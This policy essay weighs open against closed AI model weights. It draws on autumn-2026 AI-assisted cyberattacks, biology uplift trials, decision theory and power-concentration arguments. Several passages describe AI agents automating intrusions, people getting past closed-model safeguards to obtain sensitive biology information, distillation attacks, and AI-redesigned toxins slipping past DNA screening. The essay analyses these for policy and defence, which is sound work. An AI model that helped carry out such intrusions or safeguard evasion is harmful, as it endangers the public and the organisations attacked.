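The signatories admitted that open weights carry real risks of their own, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

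Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He opposed a ban too, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and broad access at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions before release.

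Both sides had commercial interests in the matter. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells chips to the companies that run open ones.

The signatories' first premise is sound, but it supports giving defenders access, which a closed operator can also do. To justify open weights, they also need evidence that closed operators serve defenders badly. The consultancy LRQA reports at least one such case, in which the model repository Hugging Face suffered an attack so large that it needed language models to sort through the activity. Hugging Face said it could not use hosted models for this, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model had almost no guardrails against security work, and no internal data left the network. LRQA cautions that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting such models. Still, a defender examining an attack has to handle hostile code,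 and an operator's filters may flag that work as an attack.

The second premise conflates flaws in ordinary software with flaws in the model. When a team finds a hole in a web server, its makers can repair it everywhere, and attackers can no longer use it. Fixing a way past an open model's refusals doesn't stop attackers, because they can keep using the old version. Outside scrutiny of an open model teaches researchers how to build the next model more safely, but it does much less to protect people from the model already in circulation.

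### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Hacking is the best test of these claims because attackers and defenders both used AI heavily that autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks to the spread of automated hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

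The most prominent tool was Artex, a free program that uses a language model to run an intrusion. The user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. Its developer put it online in August, later said that criminals had abused it, and took it down, but copies remained in circulation. The FBI warned that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little technical skill could attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). An October attack on the European Commission disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days, and the EU's response team had reportedly identified Artex (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

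In Japan, companies' reports of personal data exposed by unauthorised access rose abruptly in October. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* counts 166 reports in April, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools.

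The table counts all unauthorised access, whether or not it involved AI. It may also overstate the number of separate attacks, because when a contractor loses a client's data, both may report it. A few breaches at large contractors could therefore produce many reports. But this double counting also existed in the spring, and it would have had to grow enormously to explain a fivefold rise.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key. They took minutes to find flaws that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents were noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. In the calculation above, AI shortened *a*, the time attackers need, while many organisations had not yet applied fixes that had existed for years.

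### How much of this came from open weights

Artex is open-source software that works with closed models such as Claude and GPT as well as open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, so an attacker's use of Artex doesn't show that they used open weights. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. It attributed this to their ability, low price and lack of visible guardrails.

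This is the best public evidence against open weights, but the FBI's finding doesn't establish which route attackers used to get the model. They can download a Flash model and run it themselves, rent it from a cloud company, or buy access from DeepSeek's own service. Keeping the weights private would have blocked only the first two routes. Attackers using DeepSeek's own service would have kept their access unless DeepSeek refused them, which it could do today, so the fault in their case lies with the service's poor safeguards.

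Closed models contributed as well. The NCSC mentioned resellers alongside open models. Amazon found hackers stealing the credentials that companies use to pay for AI models, then using the stolen access to search for more. An operator can cancel stolen credentials once it notices the theft, but these groups kept finding new ones.

Nobody has a full count of the misuse of either open or closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Figures published by companies that run closed models are therefore weak evidence of the share of attacks that rely on open weights, and probably understate it.

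Open weights probably made the autumn's attacks cheaper and harder to cut off. In the British tests, the open V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what a closed model cost on the same hacking tasks. But the public evidence isn't enough to tell how many attacks would have failed without open weights. Most of the victims had weaknesses that a human intruder could have used, and attackers who lost DeepSeek's models could have turned to stolen access or to older models they had already downloaded.

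### The PHP flaws

Defenders had their own success that October. On the 21st, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, and that OpenAI believed AI had found them before attackers did. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, one bug was two years old and had stumped human developers. With AI, the researchers turned it into working attacks in two weeks.

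It was a narrow success. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Publishing a fix also creates a risk for every site that has not installed it, because attackers can compare the old program with the repaired one to find the flaw. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

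Both sides of the July dispute can cite this case. It supports the signatories' claim that defenders with strong models find serious flaws. But these defenders used closed models, so it also shows that defenders can find such flaws without open weights. If an equally able model had been free to download that summer, criminals could have searched the same code without an operator watching, and might have found the flaws first. More defenders could also have searched it, and perhaps found the flaws sooner.

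Software makers were fixing flaws at an unusually high rate. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems, had fixed over a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that as of 3 November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. This fits what the NCSC saw later that month, when the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses that organisations had neglected.

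AI therefore helps defenders most where one fix protects millions of users, and helps attackers most against organisations that are slow to install fixes. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. His agency also argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. An attacker whose agent guesses wrong can try again, but a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly shuts down a server may have to cancel operations. Open weights don't change this difference, but they make the attacker's easier task possible for more people.

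### Biology

Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first vaccines in record time, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but vaccinating most of the world took considerably longer. A model might shorten the design work, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take time. If open models make it much easier to produce a dangerous virus, Amodei is probably right that attackers would gain more.

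Researchers have tested how much models help people who lack training in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result.

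The details are less reassuring, because participants with models did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore slightly hinder novices or more than double their success rate. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect a moderate effect.

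Studies of written and computer-based tasks found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biosecurity problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In a smaller trial, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. They scored an average of 25% with only the internet and 63% with Opus 4.

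Even with a good plan, a novice has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and repeat steps that fail, and people mostly learn these skills by practice. The laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 this practical difficulty still stopped most novices, with or without AI. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have these skills and might benefit more from a model's knowledge.

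None of these studies measured what an open release adds. Anthropic tested its own closed models, and the other two trials compared people with and without AI, not open models with closed ones. Indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss, which did about as well on biology tests as o3, a leading closed model of mid-2025. Roughly that level of ability has therefore been free to download since then. The open models of late 2026 are much stronger in general, and a trial of 2025 models cannot rule out that the newer ones help more in the laboratory.

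Closed models may also offer less protection than their operators hope. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the participants with models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If that remains true, an equally capable open model adds little risk. A developer about to release a strong biology model therefore needs current evidence on how well closed models' safeguards work, and a laboratory trial of its own model with the refusals removed.

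### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general argument for control does not depend on any particular model. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need scarce materials and large factories that governments can watch. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them at home from glass, metal and a battery.

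His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

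For open weights, the argument would run like this:

1. Some future model would let a small group kill a large part of humanity, and no available defence would stop them in time.
2. If enough people could run the model, someone would use it that way.
3. Nobody can take back published weights.
4. So nobody should publish that model, and governments need the power to prevent it.

The second premise is stronger than it looks. Suppose each person with such a model has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for mass murder in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 1 in 100,000 with ten holders and 63% with a million. Testing cannot reduce the 63% much, and the risk is that high even though almost everyone has good intentions.

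Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. The urn metaphor treats each invention separately, but the same research may also produce a defence, such as a faster vaccine or a safer program. Bostrom's reply is that one exception is enough if it arrives before its defence. He considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thought only that nobody should be confident it is false. Because the hypothesis is about what will happen "at some point", a developer still needs evidence about the model it finished this week, and about the defences against it, to judge whether that model is the exception. None of the hacking described above comes near Bostrom's threshold, and the laboratory trial gives no sign that the models of 2025 did either.

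Critics also object to the remedy, because stopping every small group everywhere would require surveillance far beyond anything a free society has accepted, and whoever ran it could use it to make themselves impossible to remove. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. A rule against publishing weights is much milder but also much less effective, since it would fail if one capable developer anywhere ignored it or a thief copied the file. Anyone who fully accepts the hypothesis should therefore want more than closed weights. If the remedy seems intolerable, there is a strong reason to look for defences that work even after a dangerous ability has spread.

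### What defenders can do with the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made the case for such defences in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new ability usually needs a great deal of money and computing power. The cost then falls quickly, so more and more groups can reach the same level, and stopping them all would take increasingly intrusive controls. But there is still a delay between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments and companies should use this time to prepare for when everyone has the ability.

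The steps for defending against hacking are familiar. Software makers can use the best closed models to search their own code before comparable models are free to download, as the PHP researchers did. Operators of closed models can help by giving the maintainers of widely used software access before the general public. The maintainers then need enough staff to check and repair what the models find, and everyone else has to install the repairs. This last step seems to need the most attention, since the NCSC found that attackers still succeed through old weaknesses. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which is enough time to repair a program but often not enough to replace a hospital's outdated machines.

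In biology, defenders can make it harder to turn a plan into a virus. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that synthesise it and can screen each order for known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This obstacle remains whether the customer used an open or a closed model, but AI can weaken it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and found that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work. So one part of biological defence can be repaired almost as quickly as software, provided that DNA companies install the update and buyers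 can't go to a company that doesn't screen.

Toner's approach has limits. The buffer protects people only while attackers lack the ability, and stolen or resold access to closed models gives some of them the ability from the first day. Somebody also has to notice when the buffer begins, which requires testing closed models for dangerous abilities as soon as the models exist. And a buffer of months is too short to develop a countermeasure that takes years, unless the work started earlier. Governments can start that work before they know which virus or model will pose the threat, by stockpiling good masks, improving ventilation in public buildings and keeping vaccine factories ready.

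## Weighing a release that cannot be withdrawn

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but can't withdraw it after that. Many advocates of restriction think this justifies caution even when there is little evidence of danger. Economists have a theory of how much caution irreversibility justifies, which they first developed for decisions about forests and roads.

### The irreversibility argument

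Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, object that an open release has no "undo" function. In steps, the argument is:

1. People copy published weights so widely that nobody can trace or recall them.
2. Nobody can repair the safeguards in those copies.
3. If the model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed, everyone with a copy has that ability too.
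4. So a developer that wrongly publishes a model cannot correct the mistake, while one that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later.
5. A developer that is unsure should therefore withhold the weights until it knows more.

The LLaMA leak of 2023 supports the first premise, because Meta tried to get the weights back. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the leak began with a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop reported that someone had asked to add the link to Meta's own GitHub page.

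The largest models are a partial exception. Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA, and a government could probably find the companies in its territory that rent out Kimi K3 and order them to stop. That would make the model harder to use but would not remove the copies.

The second premise holds because people who want a flaw won't install the repair.

The third premise applies to useful abilities as well. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Many of these versions have uses that would not have occurred to Meta or Alibaba. Unexpected uses are therefore a reason to restrict a model only if the worst of them could do far more harm than the best could do good. That is plausible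 for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but not for most models.

The fourth premise also needs qualifying. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, points out that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared ancient forest never returns but a younger one may grow in its place. Published weights stay public, but the danger from them can shrink. For example, a model that breaks into web servers becomes less dangerous as owners fix their servers. Seger and colleagues accept this, and recommend withholding some models "at least initially", until society can cope with them better. Irreversibility therefore matters most where defences are slow to develop, as they would be against a new virus.

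### What waiting is worth

The theory dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied irreversible choices made by people who expect to know more later. In the OECD's example, a government can clear a forest for farming now or keep it and decide later. It knows what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, because the forest might contain valuable genetic information. Waiting lets the government use what it learns about the forest's value, because it can still clear the forest later but cannot undo the clearing.

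Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that postponing an irreversible project can be best even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

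An example with illustrative numbers shows how this works for weights. Nobody has measured the equivalents for a real model. Suppose people gain a benefit of 10 from using a model in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the model is seriously dangerous, and the developer finds out whether it is by the end of the first period. If the model is dangerous, publishing its weights causes harm of 300, while hosting it causes harm of 30 before the developer notices and withdraws it.

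| The developer's choice | Working | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never let anyone use the model | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 2 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 | 5 |
| Wait one period, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if danger appears | 10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 | 18 |

Waiting is worth 9.5, even though nobody can use the model in the first period. Publishing now is worth 5, so by a simple cost-benefit calculation it is better than not publishing, which is worth 0, but it is worse than waiting. Compared with publishing now, waiting loses 10 if the model is safe and avoids a loss of 280 if it is dangerous.

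The OECD measures the value of waiting as the improvement over the best immediate choice, here 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Traeger measures how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Without new information, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a developer that had waited would never publish and would get 0. Learning therefore adds the whole 9.5. Both measures lead to the same decision.

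Hosting does best because people use the model from the start and the operator can still withdraw it. Its advantage over publishing is 18 − 5 = 13. These figures leave out the harm from concentrating control with the operator. If that harm is greater than 13, the developer should publish instead.

### How much depends on the numbers

If the chance of danger is 1% instead of 5%, publishing now is worth 17 and waiting only 9.9, and the advantage of hosting shrinks from 13 to 2.6. Waiting beats publishing only when the chance is above about 3.4%. Suppose two people both put the harm from concentrated control at 5. The one who thinks the chance of danger is 5% should favour hosting, and the one who thinks it is 1% should favour publishing. So people with the same view of companies and governments can still disagree about openness because they differ on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

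The OECD reports a similar result from a study of real forests in Costa Rica. The study found that allowing for option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than correctly estimating the ordinary values, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. A developer would likewise do better to improve its estimates of danger and benefit than to refine how it values waiting.

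Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone acted. That is reasonable for a forest that scientists can study while it stands. For a model, some information comes from tests before release, but some comes only after thousands of outsiders alter the weights and try things the developer never considered. In the example, waiting beats publishing only if the developer has at least a 69% chance of spotting a danger if there is one. If it learns nothing while it waits, it gives up the benefit of release for no reason. A developer that wants to postpone a release should therefore be able to name the test or event that would change its mind.

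Hosting partly solves this problem, because the operator sees what large numbers of people do with the model. But the operator doesn't learn what they could do after removing the safeguards unless somebody tests for that separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### If somebody else publishes anyway

Let *q* be the chance that, while the developer waits, somebody else publishes an equally capable and equally dangerous model. If the model is safe, this makes no difference in the second period, because the developer would have published anyway. If it is dangerous, the public gets the benefit of 10 and suffers the harm of 300. This happens with a chance of 0.05*q*, so the value of waiting falls to

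9.5 − 0.05 × 290*q* = 9.5 − 14.5*q*.

Publishing now, still worth 5, is better once *q* passes about 0.31.

Hosting loses the same amount, but it starts from 18, so it stays ahead of publishing until *q* reaches about 0.90. "Someone else will publish it" is therefore a good argument against locking a model away, but a much weaker one against offering hosted access. Hosting's lead still shrinks as *q* rises, and when *q* is 0.5, hosting is better than publishing only if the harm from concentrated control is below 5.75.

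*q* depends on the developer and the length of the delay. Open models recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a closed laboratory that withholds a model for a year should expect an open one to match it within that year. Over a single month, *q* may be well below 0.31, and the developer gives up only a month's benefit. Waiting a few weeks for good tests can therefore be worthwhile even if waiting a year is not. Waiting does not improve safety if the model adds no marginal risk.

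### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may each be able to publish a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse what happens when each member of a group can act alone and all of them want what is best for everyone. Suppose ten developers have built equally dangerous models. Each tests its own model honestly, with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

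1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Even if each developer is right nine times out of ten, a group of developers can be more likely than not to release a model that should be withheld. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, whose estimate is usually too high. Similarly, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

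The 65% is probably too high for real developers with this error rate, because their errors are not independent. They use many of the same public tests and read one another's reports, so they will often miss the same danger. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 10%. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. A company that expects to gain customers by releasing a model has a motive to interpret doubtful results in favor of release.

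The curse also makes waiting less valuable. A developer with nine such rivals faces a *q* of about 0.61, which reduces the value of waiting from 9.5 to 0.6. Publishing now is worth 5, so the developer publishes, although everyone would be better off if all ten waited. Four rivals are enough to make publishing look better than waiting. Developers can therefore end up publishing because each expects another to. To avoid this, Shevlane and Dafoe asked researchers to judge publication as a policy for the whole field. Hosting is less affected and is still worth about 9.1 with nine rivals.

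Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of such a group should become less willing to act alone. Developers could share their evidence before deciding. A developer that cannot consult the others could ask what it should believe if its estimate were the highest in the group. The group could also vote. If the ten developers' errors are independent, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a dangerous model is about 1 in 7,000, though shared errors would make it much higher.

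A collective pause has a precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the risks, and they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Competing companies in several countries would find this harder, and a vote doesn't stop a developer that ignores the result.

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If a release needs approval from all ten reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a perfectly safe model has a 65% chance of being blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution. A licensing system that keeps adding required approvals will therefore hold back too many harmless models, even if every official is competent and well-meaning.

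Some critics doubt that acting alone is a problem, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that it is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the objection that mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right against their peers, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer partly that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also describe how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite. Defenders of open weights often make the same argument about AI. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether the magazine was right.

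The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for a developer to hesitate when others have seen similar evidence and decided against publishing because of the danger, but a much weaker one when they stayed closed for commercial reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and would have a motive to withhold the weights of even a harmless one, so Moonshot can infer little from their refusal to publish about whether its own model is safe.

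### Leaks and theft

Weights that a developer keeps closed may still be stolen. If theft is inevitable, the developer gives up the benefits of openness and gains little safety by withholding them.

The usual example is the leak of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had sent to outside researchers, approving requests case by case. Meta could not control what each recipient did with the files. The leak is therefore weak evidence about models that never leave the developer's computers, and a better argument against sending weights to a large group of approved outsiders.

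Two incidents that became public in October 2026 provide more evidence about the closed laboratories. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The authorities charged one of its engineers with trying to record private conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

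Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting notes and staff discussions of advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through other companies' business software. Anthropic said the intruders did not reach weights or the code of its AI systems, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*, thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

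Neither incident is reported to have involved stolen weights, though the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Both show that outsiders and employees can get close to valuable secrets. Weights are harder to steal than a conversation because the files are so large. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, which gives a company time to notice if it watches its outgoing traffic. A thief could make the transfer harder to notice by sending the file slowly, in pieces.

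Others can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, training their own models on the outputs of these closed ones (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Hosting a model therefore makes it easier for others to build a similar one, which raises *q*.

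In the example, if someone steals the weights and publishes them, the effect is the same as a release by a rival. A 20% chance of this lowers the value of hosting from 18 to 15.1, still well above the 5 from publishing. A thief who keeps the weights secret gives the public no benefit but also enables fewer attackers. Unless theft is almost certain, the risk is a reason to guard the weights better rather than publish them. But it weakens any claim that a closed model is secure from theft, particularly by a government that can work at it for years and has its own people inside the company.

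### When restriction is hard to undo

The fourth step of the irreversibility argument assumes that a developer can correct a mistaken restriction by publishing the model later. This is technically possible, but the developer may no longer want to. A company that makes its money from hosted access has a reason to conclude that the model is too dangerous to publish, and its customers cannot make it change its mind. They may also have rebuilt their work around a service that the operator can end, as users of Claude discovered in June 2026. By the time someone decides that the restriction was a mistake, the firms that would have competed with the operator may no longer exist.

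AI Frontiers calls this prospect "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their tools from a handful of companies. According to the commentary, law can make this arrangement permanent. Closed developers can easily meet rules on licensing, export and liability because they control who uses their models. Rules written around their practices keep out open developers, who don't have that control.

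The commentary recommends allowing open models by default and restricting them only on confident evidence of harm. Part of the evidence behind that advice is out of date. In August 2025 the commentary said that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is no longer true of hacking. And if a developer can soon resolve its uncertainty about harm, the lack of confident evidence is a reason to wait. But the OECD agrees that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, so a vague fear that a model might do something terrible is no reason to withhold it forever. The commentary would also accept independent tests before release if necessary, and these take some time.

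Climate policy has the same structure. The OECD notes that postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming, so an analyst has to count both. To add a second irreversible loss to the example, suppose hosting carries a 5% chance that the operator's control becomes permanent. Publishing would then be better only if permanent control were worse than a loss of 260, which is close to the 300 assigned to a harmful release. Someone who thinks lasting domination by one company or government would be as bad as a catastrophic attack could reasonably favor publishing.

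The two risks build up differently, however. One release can be enough to cause the harm of 300, but closing one model rarely gives anyone permanent control while other developers keep publishing strong models. Permanent control becomes much more likely if a rule closes all strong models. The fear of entrenchment is therefore a weak reason to publish a model that tests have shown to be dangerous, but a strong reason to oppose a general ban on open weights. It is also a reason to let restrictions expire on a fixed date unless somebody produces new evidence for renewing them, so that officials and companies have to justify keeping a model closed.

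## Weighing the danger of leaving powerful models in few hands

A law that kept every strong model closed might prevent some attacks and still leave people worse off, because a few companies would control something that everyone else needed. Jeremy Howard described how this could happen in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The white paper, whose 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to regulators, and possibly licences for developing or releasing such models.

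### How safety rules could start a struggle for access

Howard begins by observing that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. Just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to write a blackmail letter, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help with a crime, especially if its users can fine-tune it. If a regulator demands such a guarantee, a developer can satisfy it only by keeping the weights private and offering the public a narrow, filtered service, such as a chat window.

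The company's own staff can also fine-tune the model, study the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer, and switch off any restriction. They can use the model to build its successor, for example by having it write training material or find better training methods. The improved model then speeds up work on the next one, and outsiders who get only the filtered service fall further behind each time.

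Howard argued that if only a few groups hold powerful models, anyone who wants money or power will seek full access to them. He expected rich companies and governments to train their own, at an estimated cost of about $100 million, and others to obtain weights through bribery, blackmail or theft. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or the agencies that regulate access. A licensing board would attract them most, since it would choose who could build the world's most powerful technology. Howard thought that people whose main skill is pursuing profit would eventually control even organisations founded with good intentions. Governments would have to monitor private computers ever more closely, because volunteers could link their gaming machines to train a model together. He feared that a few groups would become more powerful than any state and that only violence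 could then remove them.

He says this depends on how far AI advances. If AI never becomes more than a useful office tool, licensing would do limited damage, mostly by letting established firms shape the rules in their favour. The disaster could happen only if AI became overwhelmingly powerful, which is also when licensing would be most needed.

Two of Howard's claims are hard to reconcile. He says that control will fail because weights leak and hundreds of companies can afford to train a model, but also that control will leave power in very few hands. Both can be true only if the leaks mostly reach rich people and criminals while law-abiding people keep using the filtered service. That is plausible, but there would then be many powerful groups rather than one.

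Howard also blames regulation for a gap in access that companies have since created for commercial reasons. No law forced Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to keep their best models closed, and they could still do so under Howard's remedy or if every AI rule were repealed.

### Regulating uses instead of development

Howard proposes leaving developers free to train and publish models, and regulating what people do with them. A hospital that used a model for diagnosis would have to meet medical standards. Someone who used one to commit fraud would be liable for the fraud, while the model's maker would usually be no more responsible than a paper manufacturer is for a forged cheque. Howard would also require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would protect places such as chemical laboratories directly.

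Anderljung and colleagues thought that regulating AI only in a few sensitive industries was not enough. Regulators can inspect a hospital, but criminals and hostile governments don't submit to inspection. A model may also have a dangerous ability that nobody discovers until after its release, and a regulator watching only those industries could miss it. They wanted the rules to start during development because thieves can take a model before anyone deploys it.

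The white paper concedes a good deal about concentrated power. It names the problem near the end, alongside the abuse of government power and the capture of regulators by industry, although Howard wrote in a footnote that he had not seen anyone mention or address it. The white paper briefly suggests that governments act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to systems with low risk and high benefit. Models trained with less than some large amount of computing could be exempt from regulation, and smaller developers could get help with the cost of compliance. The white paper also describes open release as a potentially important public good, which developers should delay only where a model may be dangerous, much as security researchers withhold news of a flaw until it is fixed. In a later article, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) listed the concentration of power among AI's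 potential harms but still wanted governments to oversee how companies develop and release models.

These concessions help small developers, but wide access to low-risk systems doesn't address Howard's main concern, the handful of people with full access to the strongest models. The white paper leaves open who should hold the licensing power and what should restrain them.

Howard's remedy has the opposite weakness. Liability works well against a hospital or a bank, which can be found and has assets, but it does little against an attacker nobody can identify or after a pandemic has begun. Protecting infrastructure helps in some of these cases, as the screening of DNA orders shows, but only where somebody controls a step the attacker needs.

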